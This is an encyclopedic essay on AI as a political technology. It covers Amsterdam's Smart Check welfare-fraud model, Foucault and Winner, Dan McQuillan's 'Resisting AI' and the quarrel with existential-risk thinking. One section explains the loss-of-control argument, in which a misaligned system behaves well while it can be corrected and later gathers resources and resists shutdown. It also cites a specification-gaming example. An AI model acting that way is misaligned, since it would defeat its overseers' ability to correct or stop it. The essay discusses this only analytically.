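# AI as a political technology: critics of concentrated power and their dispute with existential-risk thinking

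## What it means to call AI a political technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work people associate with thinking, such as recognising a face, estimating whether a borrower will repay, or writing a letter or a program. A political technology is one whose design or use determines who can govern, watch, exclude or command whom. Many social scientists and activists consider AI a political technology. These critics disagree about much else, but they agree that AI's main danger is the power it gives to the states and companies that own and deploy it. Existential-risk theorists worry most that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The two groups often look at the same companies and systems, and since the mid-2010s they have gradually entered a long dispute about what is wrong with them.

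### A fraud score in Amsterdam

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began to design Smart Check, a program to pick out which new benefit applications were worth investigating. Caseworkers made that choice at the time, and more than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which came out of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. During an investigation, officials can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be delayed. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and catch more errors. It projected that up to 125 residents would avoid debt collection and that it would save €2.4 million a year.

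On paper, no one gains power from a program like this. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register, in its entry *Researchworthiness*, lists the steps after a flag: one enforcement officer checks whether the case deserves investigation, another investigates, and an employee of a different department makes the final decision. All of these officials already had their powers. The program changed who selected people for this process. Many caseworkers used to do it one file at a time, but now a small team of data scientists and managers did it once, for everybody, when they picked the model's inputs, its training records and its test of fairness.

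Applicants gained much less say. The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, got the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the whole experiment, arguing that the method was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued. Elected councillors learned of the pilot in the month it was due to launch.

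In the pilot, Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 applications, flagged more people than the city had wanted, and did no better than caseworkers at finding the cases that deserved a second look. It also wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped it in November 2023. The caseworkers who took the job back had shown the same bias against Dutch nationals and women in the city's own analysis, so critics cannot object that Smart Check replaced a fair human process. A better objection concerns who set the rules and who could contest them. The record on that is mixed, because claimants could not stop the pilot but a politician who had to answer to the city council could.

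### How a model learns a target

Smart Check is a machine-learning model, and most of what people now call AI works in the same general way. A model is a formula with adjustable parts. During training, the model makes a prediction for each example, a second formula measures how far the predictions are from the desired answers, and the training program adjusts the parts to reduce that difference. After many repetitions, the model does well on the chosen target, but it does well on other things only to the extent that they correlate with that target.

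Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients. It therefore learned to predict what city employees had concluded in cases they themselves had decided to open, which is only a proxy for fraud. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, pointed out that if investigators had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn that the group cheats more.

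To classify a new applicant, the trained model combined 15 characteristics, such as assets, the number of addresses on file and earlier benefits, into a risk score. A cut-off then determined whether the applicant was labelled "research-worthy". Lowering the cut-off means more people face investigation, though nothing about them has changed.

The team also had to define fairness. Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions, some of which are incompatible. Amsterdam chose to require that different groups be wrongly investigated at similar rates. The first version failed this test because it wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities at almost double the rate of people with Western ones. The data scientists then gave less weight in the training data to non-Western applicants with serious errors in their files, and more weight to Western applicants with such errors.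 This closed the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in testing, but in the pilot Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged at a higher rate than non-Dutch applicants.

The language models behind chatbots generate text instead of sorting people, but they are also trained toward a target that somebody chose. A company first trains the model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next fragment of a word. To write, the program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers then train the model further toward a second chosen target, rewarding answers that human raters or automatic tests mark as good. People could see what each of Smart Check's 15 characteristics contributed to a score, but nobody can do the same for the billions of numbers in a large language model.

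### Foucault's tower and Winner's bridges

The French philosopher Michel Foucault popularized the phrase "political technology". In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), he uses it for the methods by which institutions make people useful and obedient, often without violence. These methods are piecemeal and not confined to any single institution. The best-known example, in the chapter "Panopticism", is a prison that the English reformer Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. A ring of backlit cells surrounds a tower. An inspector in the tower can see every inmate, but the inmates can never tell whether anyone is looking. They must assume that someone is, so they behave even when the inspector is absent.

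Foucault argues that the Panopticon works no matter who sits in the tower or why, and that it lets fewer people exercise power over more. Because it can be used in hospitals, schools and workshops as easily as in prisons, he calls it "a figure of political technology" separable from any particular use.

Some of this fits AI closely. Foucault describes two old ways of handling dangerous people: towns expelled lepers as a group, and during plagues they inspected and registered each resident. Nineteenth-century institutions combined the two, as does risk scoring, which assesses each applicant on 15 characteristics and then divides all applicants into two groups. The rest of the comparison is weaker, because the tower disciplines people through their knowledge of it. Applicants who don't know how their number of past addresses affects their score can't adjust their behaviour to it.

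Bentham's answer to the fear of tyranny was that any member of the public could walk into the tower and inspect the inspectors. Amsterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register offers a weaker form of this check, since anyone can read it. But in September 2025 the entry still listed better judgement than a staff member's among the model's advantages, although a pilot two years earlier had found no such advantage.

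Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, asked the more general question in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" and gave two reasons for answering yes. One is that a design can settle a dispute within a community. His famous example is the New York planner Robert Moses, who supposedly built parkway overpasses too low for buses to keep poorer and Black residents away from the public beaches. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later cast doubt on the story, noting that the rules already kept buses off those parkways. Another of Winner's examples involves no bad intent. A mechanical tomato harvester developed at the University of California was economical only on large farms, and most of the smaller growers went out of business. *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis* (2024) argues that this matters for computing because political change takes place without the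 discussion and debate that would normally come with it.

Winner also calls some technologies political because they require a certain kind of authority, and others because they suit one. He distinguishes these two claims, which are very different. An atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command. Solar panels suit local control, though a central utility can run them too.

Neither ground implies that machines hold opinions. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) argues that AI artifacts are products of politics and also produce it, and that this is separate from whether they have political views. A chatbot could give carefully balanced answers about an election and still increase its owner's power.

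AI designs that settle disputes are easy to find. Amazon's French warehouses gave workers hand-held scanners, and software recorded an "idle time" whenever a scanner went unused for ten minutes or more. *Employee monitoring* (2024), published by the CNIL, France's data-protection authority, explains that it imposed a €32 million fine partly because workers might have to justify any interruption. Amazon replied that the measure served to catch supply-chain problems and, SecurityWeek reported, said it would raise the threshold to 30 minutes. In December 2025 France's highest administrative court ruled that the indicators were lawful but that keeping them all for 31 days was not, and cut the fine to €15 million, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026). Employers and unions have long fought over how long a worker may stop before having to explain it.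 Amazon set that limit through its software and could change it by changing a setting.

The claim that AI requires a certain kind of authority is much harder to support. One argument for it is that few organisations can pay for the chips and data centres needed to train the largest models, so few will own such models. That may be true of the largest models at present prices, but not of AI in general. Amsterdam, for example, built Smart Check in-house for an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

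A second argument, which seems right about fraud scores, is that a score is useless without central records and an office with the power to act on it. But much of the coercion comes from a score's purpose rather than the statistics. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits and had never applied. That program would also need records and an office, but the office would hand out money. The two programs plainly need not treat people alike. If they had to, my reading of Winner's distinction would be wrong.

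It seems plausible that administrative AI suits central authority, but cases like these are not enough to show the stronger claim that AI requires it.

Inspecting the model will not settle such questions either. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) locates AI's political significance in how people interpret and live with a system over time, as well as in what stays hidden inside the "black box". Amsterdam, for example, had chosen a type of model that people can inspect and disclosed the variables, but the argument continued because opponents objected to scoring applicants at all.

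### Three claims that critics run together

Critics of AI often mix up three claims that need different evidence: that the powerful use AI, that AI favours the powerful, and that nobody could build AI that doesn't favour the powerful.

A purchase contract or a register entry is enough to show that the powerful use AI, as Amsterdam's welfare department did. But the department also used telephones and filing cabinets, and the fact that it used a tool doesn't show whether the tool harmed claimants, helped them, or did neither.

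The claim that AI favours the powerful means that it adds more to the power of those who already have money, data and authority than to the power of the people they govern or employ. Testing this claim requires looking at what both groups gain, including the help a claimant might get from a chatbot in drafting an appeal, and comparing AI with whatever it replaced. Dan McQuillan, whose *Resisting AI* (2022) is the fullest single statement of the critics' case, writes that "socially applied AI has a tendency to punch down", because its statistical errors fall on the less privileged. Smart Check fits this description because everyone it wrongly flagged was applying for welfare, even though its errors in the pilot fell more on Dutch nationals than on foreigners. A fairness test that compares one group of applicants with another cannot detect a burden that falls on applicants as a whole.

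The claim that nobody could build AI any other way is the strictest form of Winner's "requires", and one sound counterexample would disprove it. Its defenders can make the narrower claim that nobody will build AI any other way under present ownership and law. That may well be true, but it is a claim about institutions, which can change while the technique stays the same.

Each of these claims suggests a different remedy. If the problem is only that the wrong people use AI, new rules or new users might be enough. If AI tends to favour those who already hold power, people with less power need protections, such as a right to contest a score or a ban on scoring in some settings. Refusing to build AI at all follows most naturally from the claim that AI must favour the powerful, and evidence for the milder claims is not enough to justify it.

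### The argument from loss of control

The case for existential risk starts from the same gap between a training target and what people wanted from it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from human intentions, and call it specification gaming when a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose. In a weak system, these are nuisances that developers can fix. But companies are building more capable systems that pursue goals over long tasks with little supervision, because such systems are useful. Training rewards behaviour but gives developers no reliable way to set the goal behind it. Even without malice, a capable system with a somewhat wrong goal could have reason to behave well while people can still correct it, and later to gather resources and resist being switched off, since almost any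 goal is easier to reach that way. If such systems outdid people at science, planning and persuasion, people might be unable to stop them, and humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future. Grey and Segerie define an existential risk as a threat from which humanity could never recover its full potential, so people would have no chance to learn from the first failure. Each step can be disputed, but the argument does not depend much on who owns the system, because an owner who loses control of it is in the same position as everyone else.

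### How the two literatures grew apart

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the idea of runaway machine intelligence from I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" of 1966, in which a machine repeatedly improves itself, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's concerns attracted readers and funders from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Critics of concentrated power started from other work, including Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), on racism in search engines, and Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019).

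Two publications from 2016 show how far apart the two sides' starting points were. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues considered how an imaginary cleaning robot might go wrong, for instance by switching off its vision so that it would find no mess. Reporters at ProPublica examined a score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had marked Black people as higher risk at almost twice the rate of white people. Both publications described a system that did well by some measure but failed the people it was supposed to serve. However, the robot's designers and users had the same interests, whereas a court and a defendant do not.

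The split later extended to research institutes. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021. She and the philosopher Émile Torres have since coined the acronym TESCREAL for the ideologies they blame for the pursuit of general AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare DAIR's research philosophy with a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established existential-risk organisation. MIRI wants governments to coordinate on an "off switch" for the development of superintelligent AI. DAIR wants the communities that a technology affects to share in designing it and to be free to refuse it. The comparison probably overstates the distance between more typical members of the two camps, because it uses only one text from each and MIRI is among the most pessimistic voices in its own.

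Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe the critical tradition as fatalistic, with a sense that AI's harms are too deep for governance to fix. This is in tension with their remark that the tradition favours regulation and helped shape the European Union's AI Act. The existential-risk camp also considers concentrated power. Grey and Segerie list it among the risks of AI, and they count a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction.

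## Dan McQuillan's argument in Resisting AI

Dan McQuillan thinks the harms of AI have a common cause. Most critics take up one harm at a time, such as a biased score or an underpaid workforce, which makes each look like something a better design could fix. McQuillan lectures in creative and social computing at Goldsmiths, University of London. He earlier completed a doctorate in experimental particle physics, worked with people with learning disabilities, and did digital human-rights work at Amnesty International. His book came out in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. McKane Andrus, a former researcher at the Partnership on AI, which promotes responsible AI, had often felt that a general theory of why the technology hurts people was missing. Andrus and tang think McQuillan supplies one (*Resisting AI ft. Dan McQuillan*, 2022).

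McQuillan's theory starts with deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, which finds correlations and optimises for a target. Because its workings are opaque, nobody can give a person a proper reason for a decision. In a government office, it puts distance between officials and the people they decide about, which makes it easier to withhold what those people need. When budgets shrink, officials use it to decide who goes without, and some of those people lose ordinary legal protection. In the extreme case, it helps decide who lives. The evidence is fairly good for the early steps of the theory and weaker for the later ones.

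### What he counts as AI

In *Resisting AI*, McQuillan criticises what he calls an "apparatus", a layered arrangement of technology, institutions and ideology. Deep learning is his technical example, but he extends the argument to any later system that offers statistical optimisation as a solution to social problems. Some of his cases involve older algorithms that don't use machine learning.

This definition makes the argument harder to test. If "AI" includes the office that turns people away, then AI excludes people whenever an office with a model does, regardless of what the model contributes. McQuillan's defence is that people only ever encounter the code through an office. That seems accurate as a description, but he also traces the exclusion to AI's "core operations", which is a claim about the code. Checking that claim requires finding out what changes when an office that already ranks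 people replaces its old method with a model.

### Correlation and the missing reason

Chapter 1 explains how deep learning works and describes the low-paid labour and server farms behind it. A deep-learning model is trained toward a target much as Smart Check was, but it has many layers of adjustable calculations, each combining the results of the layer before. A model trained to sort people in effect draws a boundary through the data between one group and another. Training uses whatever correlates with the target, without establishing why it does.

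One of McQuillan's examples of what can go wrong is NarxCare, an American database that gives patients an overdose risk score for doctors and pharmacists to consult. Vets write opioid prescriptions for dogs in the owner's name, so some people with sick pets looked like likely addicts. In *Deep Learning and Human Disposability*, an extract adapted from the book, McQuillan (2022) reports that hospitals and doctors refused painkillers to patients with serious conditions such as endometriosis. The system has also treated past sexual abuse as a predictor of addiction.

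Counting the dog prescriptions is an error that better records would fix. Using a history of sexual abuse as a predictor is different because the correlation may be real. If it is, a more accurate model would more reliably block abuse survivors from getting medicine. McQuillan's case is strongest here because it does not depend on AI being bad at prediction. Chapter 2 relies more on AI's brittleness, its strange failures and how those failures affect people who are already marginalised, so that part of the argument weakens as models improve.

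McQuillan also discusses opacity in Chapter 2. Due process means, roughly, that people can learn why a decision went against them and respond to someone who can change it. When Hendrix (2025) interviewed him about the book's claims for *Is an Anti-Fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Possible?*, he said that with neural networks, no one can really explain why the model identified a particular person as risky.

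His own examples mostly involve a different kind of opacity, in which someone knows the reasons for a decision but withholds them. He offers the American no-fly list as the prototype, and officials keep its criteria secret. Airbnb scored would-be guests on traits such as "badness" and neuroticism, and it banned some users with excellent reviews, apparently because of people they associated with, though Airbnb will not confirm this. In both cases a court could order the reasons disclosed. A deep network poses a harder problem because there may be no short, true reason to disclose. Even then, lawmakers could require an inspectable model, such as the one Amsterdam chose for Smart Check.

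McQuillan argues that ethical principles, regulation, technical fixes and human reviewers all do little to limit these harms. Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2024), in a review of *Resisting AI*, admires the book but disputes this point. The campaign group noyb had used the European Union's data-protection law so effectively that Meta, in the reviewer's account, was holding its new platform Threads back from the EU largely for fear of litigation. That is a real constraint on a very large company, but delaying a social network is very different from giving a benefit claimant a hearing. The French ruling on Amazon's scanners partly supports each side, since it limited the company's record-keeping but let it go on measuring idle time.

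### Bureaucracy with and without neural networks

In Chapter 3, McQuillan discusses the use of AI models in bureaucracies, drawing on Hannah Arendt's view that bureaucracy involves a thoughtlessness that lets ordinary officials take part in terrible things. An official who acts on a model's score need not think about the person it describes, and the score's designer never meets that person. McQuillan calls the result structural violence. Rossi (2022), in a review titled *Resisting AI*, quotes his definition of it as harm that institutions do to people by "preventing them from meeting their fundamental needs". This harm has victims but no attacker, as when someone's benefits are wrongly stopped. McQuillan's cases include the Dutch and Australian welfare scandals.

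Arendt was writing about human officials who worked with paper files, which makes her analysis difficult to apply to AI. Milan Stürmer and Mark Carrigan, who reviewed the book for the London School of Economics, find that McQuillan seldom goes beyond earlier anti-fascists' criticism of bureaucracy. They also see a gap between his clear technical explanations and his political analysis. David Golumbia, in a 2023 review for the journal *Critical AI*, found him more interested in social effects than in technical detail, but singled out his attention to the "hidden and undercompensated labour" that machine learning requires.

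McQuillan would accept much of this. He calls AI "an upgrade to the existing bureaucratic order", and in another essay he describes it as intensifying bureaucracy and the derivatives market. His argument therefore depends on AI making things worse rather than on its being new, and some of his comparisons weaken that claim. He likens AI to Horizon, the British Post Office accounting system whose false shortfalls led to the wrongful prosecution of branch managers. Horizon ruined lives without any machine learning. He says AI can do such harm on a larger scale, but Horizon was already national, as was the Australian scheme.

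A model more plausibly adds the ability to rank people on variables that no caseworker would think to combine, and it makes the ranking look scientific. Andrus and tang think this scientific appearance explains much of AI's appeal to institutions, because a score lets them cut costs in a way that looks objective and is hard to challenge. They draw this claim about officials' motives from the book, and interviews and procurement records could support or undermine it.

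The comparison with finance is less convincing. George (2024), in a review also titled *Resisting AI*, traces it to the sociologist Randy Martin's work on derivatives, contracts that split an asset into separate risks that traders can price and sell. McQuillan sees the same operation when a model splits people into risk factors. In the 2025 interview he went further and said any deep-learning model contains the same kind of speculation as the financial products behind the 2008 crash. Lenders and insurers price people by risk, but most models are not used to trade anything, and an image classifier that is wrong about a tumour does not fail in the way a mortgage bond does.

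### Exclusion outside the law

Chapter 4 starts with the years after that crash, when public bodies faced more need with less money. A ranking is useful to their managers because it turns a shortage into a series of judgments about which individuals deserve help. McQuillan calls this rationing and adds that it hides a political choice, since governments could have raised the money instead.

McQuillan then turns to the state of exception, a condition in which the law no longer protects some people in the ordinary way. Carl Schmitt, a German thinker who joined the Nazi Party, held in the 1920s that the sovereign may suspend the law for the public good. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben uses "bare life" for a person whom such a suspension has stripped of political and civil existence, and he treats the camp as the place where the suspension becomes permanent. McQuillan applies the idea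 to smaller, scattered cases, in which someone crosses a statistical threshold, perhaps without knowing it, and loses access to a flight, a drug or a payment. The decision has the force of law even though no law sets out its grounds. He calls these cases "algorithmic states of exception" and warns of a "virtual camp" that could appear wherever decisions are automated.

Few of his examples fit the concept well. Many American states threaten doctors with professional penalties if they do not use databases such as NarxCare, so the law supports the use of the score and has not been suspended. Airbnb is a private company turning away customers. His clearest cases of people without legal protection are refugees in camps such as Moria in Greece, and governments put them there through ordinary policy. Claimants in Amsterdam kept their legal status throughout the pilot.

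"A decision without a remedy" would describe most of these cases more accurately than "exception" in Schmitt's sense. A legislature can add a remedy to NarxCare, for example by giving patients the right to see their scores and have them corrected. Under Schmitt's exception, nobody can grant a remedy, because the power that could do so is the one that suspended the law. McQuillan thinks no liberal mechanism of reform will help, and calling these cases exceptions makes that conclusion look more natural than the cases themselves do.

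### Who may live

The chain ends in necropolitics, the title of Chapter 4. The philosopher Achille Mbembe uses the word for the power to decide who may live and who is exposed to death. McQuillan applies it mostly to organised neglect. A state keeps housing or healthcare scarce, some people die of causes it could have prevented, and a model's ranking makes their deaths look like the result of something wrong with them.

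McQuillan draws much of his support in the published extract from the Covid-19 pandemic. British guidelines in the first wave counted patients with autism, mental disorders or learning disabilities as "frail", which lowered their priority for ventilators. Some local doctors sent blanket do-not-resuscitate notices to disabled people. McQuillan also cites an estimate of 120,000 excess deaths linked to the first years of austerity. But people, rather than AI, wrote the guidelines and notices, and ministers cut the budgets. He reports that researchers built hundreds of AI tools to predict who had the virus or would fall seriously ill, and that reviews found none made a real difference.

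McQuillan presents the pandemic as a forewarning, so he did not overlook the missing link. He writes that AI "will" become a necropolitical form of government, and that a severe enough crisis is all it would take. The pandemic does show that a rich democracy can rank disabled people's lives below others' without anyone rebelling, and a government willing to do that by circular would presumably do it by software. Whether software would kill more people than the circular is a separate question, and answering it would require comparing deaths under a model with deaths under the procedure it replaced.

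The Victorian eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed correlation and regression, and McQuillan also argues that their project of sorting human beings persists in the mathematics. They did develop these methods, but his reasoning would also undermine his own case against austerity. That case relies on estimates of excess deaths, which compare the deaths that occurred with the number predicted by a statistical model, using the same family of methods. Who invented a method seems to matter far less than what people use it to sort and what they do to those at the bottom.

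### The fascism thesis

McQuillan argues that AI, because of its core operations, "lends itself to 'fascization'", by which he means solutions that move in the direction of fascism. He denies that AI is fascist or that it is deterministically linked to fascism, so his claim is less crude than the subtitle, *An Anti-fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, suggests.

McQuillan takes his definition of fascism from the historian Roger Griffin, who condensed it to "palingenetic ultranationalism", the belief that a nation, understood as an ethnic community, must be reborn out of decadence. McQuillan argues that such ideas can exist for a long time with little effect, but become a serious force when the existing system seems unable to resolve a crisis and elites turn to fascists to protect their own position. In his account, AI then contributes in two ways.

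One of McQuillan's arguments is that AI has an affinity, or "resonance", with fascism. He was already using the word "resonance" in *Non-Fascist AI* (McQuillan, 2019), where he argued that authoritarian tendencies arise where AI's operations meet the surrounding political conditions. A classifier divides people, and fascism depends on dividing people into us and them. Andrus and tang compare the idea to Langdon Winner's account of technologies that need a certain social order to function. They think McQuillan goes further, because he also considers how a technology makes some ways of seeing the world feel natural.

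The other is amplification. AI worsens inequality and insecurity, and those are the troubles fascists promise to end.

The claim of affinity is the weaker of the two. Nearly every institution classifies people, including a hospital that decides whom to vaccinate first. Fascism also treats membership of the nation as fixed by blood, whereas a risk model's boundary moves whenever someone retrains it. McQuillan himself says that AI can mark people as disposable along any decision boundary, whether or not it follows race. This makes AI useful to many kinds of harsh government and weakens its link to ultranationalism in particular. His best answer is that institutions come to treat a score as a trait. Once an institution labels a family high-risk, people stop asking what happened to that family and start asking what is wrong with it, and that way of thinking does suit the far right.

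Stürmer and Carrigan call the link between AI and fascism tenuous, but see more promise in McQuillan's claim that AI amplifies "the social contradictions that fascism will claim to solve". On this view, AI can aid fascism over time without being fascist itself. They regret that he leaves the idea undeveloped. In a harsher 2022 review in *Justice, Power and Resistance*, Toni Selkälä objected that a critique of AI should not rest on a caricature of it and called the book more of a manifesto than a theory. That seems too dismissive of the early chapters, whose examples are specific enough to check, but more accurate about the passages on camps and eugenics.

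### Generative AI and the far right

McQuillan told Hendrix in March 2025 that he had not expected language models to imitate writing so well so soon, and that the public's enthusiasm had surprised him. But he thought his broad argument held, and that the recent fusion of Silicon Valley with far-right politics was very much what he had been writing about.

He had set out the amplification argument in more detail that January, after Britain's Labour government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan. *Labour's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that ministers who will not challenge powerful interests promise that AI will repair public services, but the services get worse because they needed teachers, doctors and sound buildings instead. Meanwhile, in his account, algorithms single out groups of people to blame, and voters who feel abandoned move to the right. McQuillan points out that there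 had already been violent attacks on immigrants in regions the plan identified for new data centres.

This is a forecast about voters, and researchers could in principle test it by comparing places where officials automated services with similar places where they did not. The attacks came before the plan, so they are evidence of the crisis he describes but not yet of AI's contribution to it.

His other main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation that Elon Musk led in the second Trump administration. McQuillan recounts in *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover* how DOGE set out to review all 76,000 contracts of the Department of Veterans Affairs within 30 days. By the second day it had a tool for this, an ordinary language model with written instructions. Contracts for infrastructure directly supporting patient care were "not munchable", meaning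 safe from cancellation, while contracts for diversity programmes were "munchable".

The politics here came from the plain-English instructions, not from any hidden resonance, and another government could have written the opposite. Yet the episode supports a different part of McQuillan's case better than most examples in the book. A purge of contracts on that scale would normally need the cooperation of many officials who understand them, and some would object, delay or explain what a contract was for. Using a model, a handful of outsiders could go ahead without them. Bureaucracy can be thoughtless, as Arendt feared, but it also restrains a government because it is slow and involves many people, and AI can remove that restraint.

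McQuillan attributes the wider change mainly to the collapse of existing political systems, not to technology, and says that centralised, digitised states had left themselves open to attack from within. To explain why investors spend billions on machines he considers useless, he turns to Ernst Jünger, a German nationalist writer who welcomed the industrialised destruction of the First World War as the birth of a new order. But the spending needs no such explanation if the machines are useful, and by 2026 they plainly were. In *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum*, McQuillan (2026) also argues that European governments cannot escape the change by building their own AI, and that this push for "digital sovereignty" helps what he now calls technofascism.

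### Protein folding

Hendrix also raised with McQuillan an objection that many readers will have, which is that AI is being used to predict how proteins fold. Predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence helps biologists understand diseases and design drugs, and neural networks have made it much faster. McQuillan replied that his critique also covers the neural networks used for this work. He called them a kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, but AlphaFold, the best-known system, learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already worked out.

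McQuillan's argument fails at an early step when applied to predicting protein structures. The system doesn't classify people, so there is no claimant who is owed a reason and no official deciding a case. Biologists can also check a doubtful prediction in the laboratory. Only the Chapter 1 objections to the energy and labour these systems consume still apply, along with questions about who owns the systems. McQuillan's introduction applies the argument to deep learning and reinforcement learning as a whole, so his answer to Hendrix is consistent with the book. But most of the harms he describes come from institutions using AI on people, and they give little reason to resist a network that predicts the shapes of molecules.

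A beneficial use therefore does not refute the case against scoring welfare applicants, but it does refute the inference from that case to resisting neural networks in general. McQuillan has responded by rejecting the demand for balance. In a February 2023 post that HOLO's *It's Not Time to Chat with AI, But to Resist it* (2023) quotes, he wrote that AI's social benefits were still speculative while the harms had been "empirically demonstrated". That was already wrong for biology when he wrote it. Two years later he told Hendrix that a middle position was inappropriate to the times because centrist politics had incubated the far right. Even if that is true of politics, it does not establish whether a particular model does more good than harm.

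### Councils, commons and decomputing

The last three chapters set out an alternative. In chapter 5, McQuillan draws on feminist philosophers of science, who hold that people at the bottom of an institution can see things about it that its managers cannot. He wants the people at the bottom to count as experts on the problems AI is said to solve. He also borrows the idea from "post-normal science" that when a problem is urgent and cannot be reproduced in a laboratory, as with climate change, the people who live with it should help judge the evidence.

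In Chapter 6, McQuillan proposes that the people a system affects form workers' councils in their workplaces and people's councils outside them, and decide directly whether to accept the system. He distinguishes these from citizens' juries, which let participants discuss a technology after someone else has made the important decisions. The councils would practise mutual aid, in which people meet one another's needs without first sorting the deserving from the undeserving. In Chapter 7 he adds commoning, in which the people who depend on a resource manage it together. His favourite precedent is the Lucas Plan of the 1970s, in which workers at the British arms manufacturer Lucas Aerospace, facing redundancy, designed socially useful products they could make. The plan failed, and McQuillan says that such efforts also need political power.

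Since at least June 2024 he has called the programme "decomputing". It begins with refusing new hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that house AI's chips. It borrows from degrowth, a movement that wants economies to stop aiming for growth, and includes what he calls de-automatisation, which means undoing the rule-bound habits that made institutions easy to automate. The councils would judge tools by "conviviality", a standard he takes from the social critic Ivan Illich, asking for instance how a tool affects relations between people. McQuillan's model is the GKN car-parts factory in Italy, where workers occupied the plant and set out to switch production from lorry axles to cargo bikes and solar panels.

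Even sympathetic reviewers wanted more than this. Stürmer and Carrigan call one description of the new apparatus nebulous and complain that McQuillan never considers whether AI might help with decentralised coordination or fair allocation. Andrus and tang had hoped he would sketch some anti-fascist systems. Rossi, who worked full time while raising a family, doubts that people in that position have time for councils. McQuillan told Hendrix that many readers had asked for a plan, but he had only meant to offer a general pattern that unions or disability groups could fill in as they saw fit.

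That is a fair answer to a demand for blueprints, but it does not answer the objection that the pattern has done badly in practice. Nathan Schneider, in a review of *Resisting AI*, calls the recent record of such assemblies "tragically meager", especially against platform companies and authoritarian states. The closest he could find to a major victory over corporate AI was the strike by the Writers Guild of America, a conventional trade union. McQuillan now counts unions among his councils, which improves the record but makes his proposal less distinctive.

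McQuillan wants to return power to local, directly democratic councils, but crowds attacked asylum seekers in some of the places he has in mind, and a council there might vote to exclude the same people. He expects solidarity to prevent this. The protection would then depend on solidarity rather than on the councils themselves, and a council without it could be crueller than a distant ministry bound by law.

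The other problem is that McQuillan treats scarcity largely as something governments create. This is plausible for welfare budgets, but much less so for ventilators in the first weeks of a pandemic or for donated livers. A council with one liver and two patients must also choose between them. It could do so more openly than an algorithm, and with more care for the person it turned down, but it would still need some rule, and mutual aid does not supply one.

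## How risk scores decide who gets welfare benefits

Welfare offices investigated poor people long before they had models. In 1984 a Dutch office cut off benefits to Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, after a neighbour who worked at the office secretly noted a male friend's visits. She went to court and won, as the Pulitzer Center recounts. The useful question about risk scores is what changes for a claimant when a model takes over part of the investigating.

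### One application, step by step

Suppose a cleaner in Amsterdam loses most of her hours and applies for welfare during the Smart Check pilot. She has moved twice in the past year and has claimed benefits before. The program takes her address and housing situation from the population register, and her income, assets and earlier benefits from the welfare department's files. It turns this information into 15 numbers, called features. If the register has one of her old addresses wrong, the mistake goes into her score before anyone opens her file.

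If an applicant scores 0.58, the program labels her application "research-worthy", because her score is above the cut-off of 0.56 reported in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. With a cut-off of 0.60, the application would go to an ordinary caseworker.

The people who chose the features and the cut-off now hold most of the discretion, though staff keep some. Under the procedure in the Algorithm Register, an ordinary caseworker could still send an unflagged application to the enforcement department, but only an enforcement officer could send a flagged one back.

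A flag also increases the burden of proof, though this isn't written in any rule. Every applicant has to show that she qualifies, but a flagged applicant has to show more, to an investigator with wider powers, and her money may arrive late. Because a score of 0.58 isn't an accusation she can answer, she has to explain whatever the investigator finds odd. If the department rejects her, she can appeal, but the argument will be about her income and savings rather than the flag. If the department clears her after a six-week delay, she has nothing to appeal.

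### Why most flags can be wrong

How often a fraud flag is correct depends heavily on how rare fraud is. In a hypothetical city with 100,000 claimants, 2% are committing fraud. The city's model flags 80% of the fraudulent claimants and 10% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| All claimants | 11,400 | 88,600 | 100,000 |

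Only 1,600 of the 11,400 flags (14%) are correct. The model is still informative, because a flagged claimant is seven times as likely to be committing fraud as one picked at random. But honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces thousands of false flags. For half the flags to be correct, the model could flag no more than about 1.6% of honest claimants.

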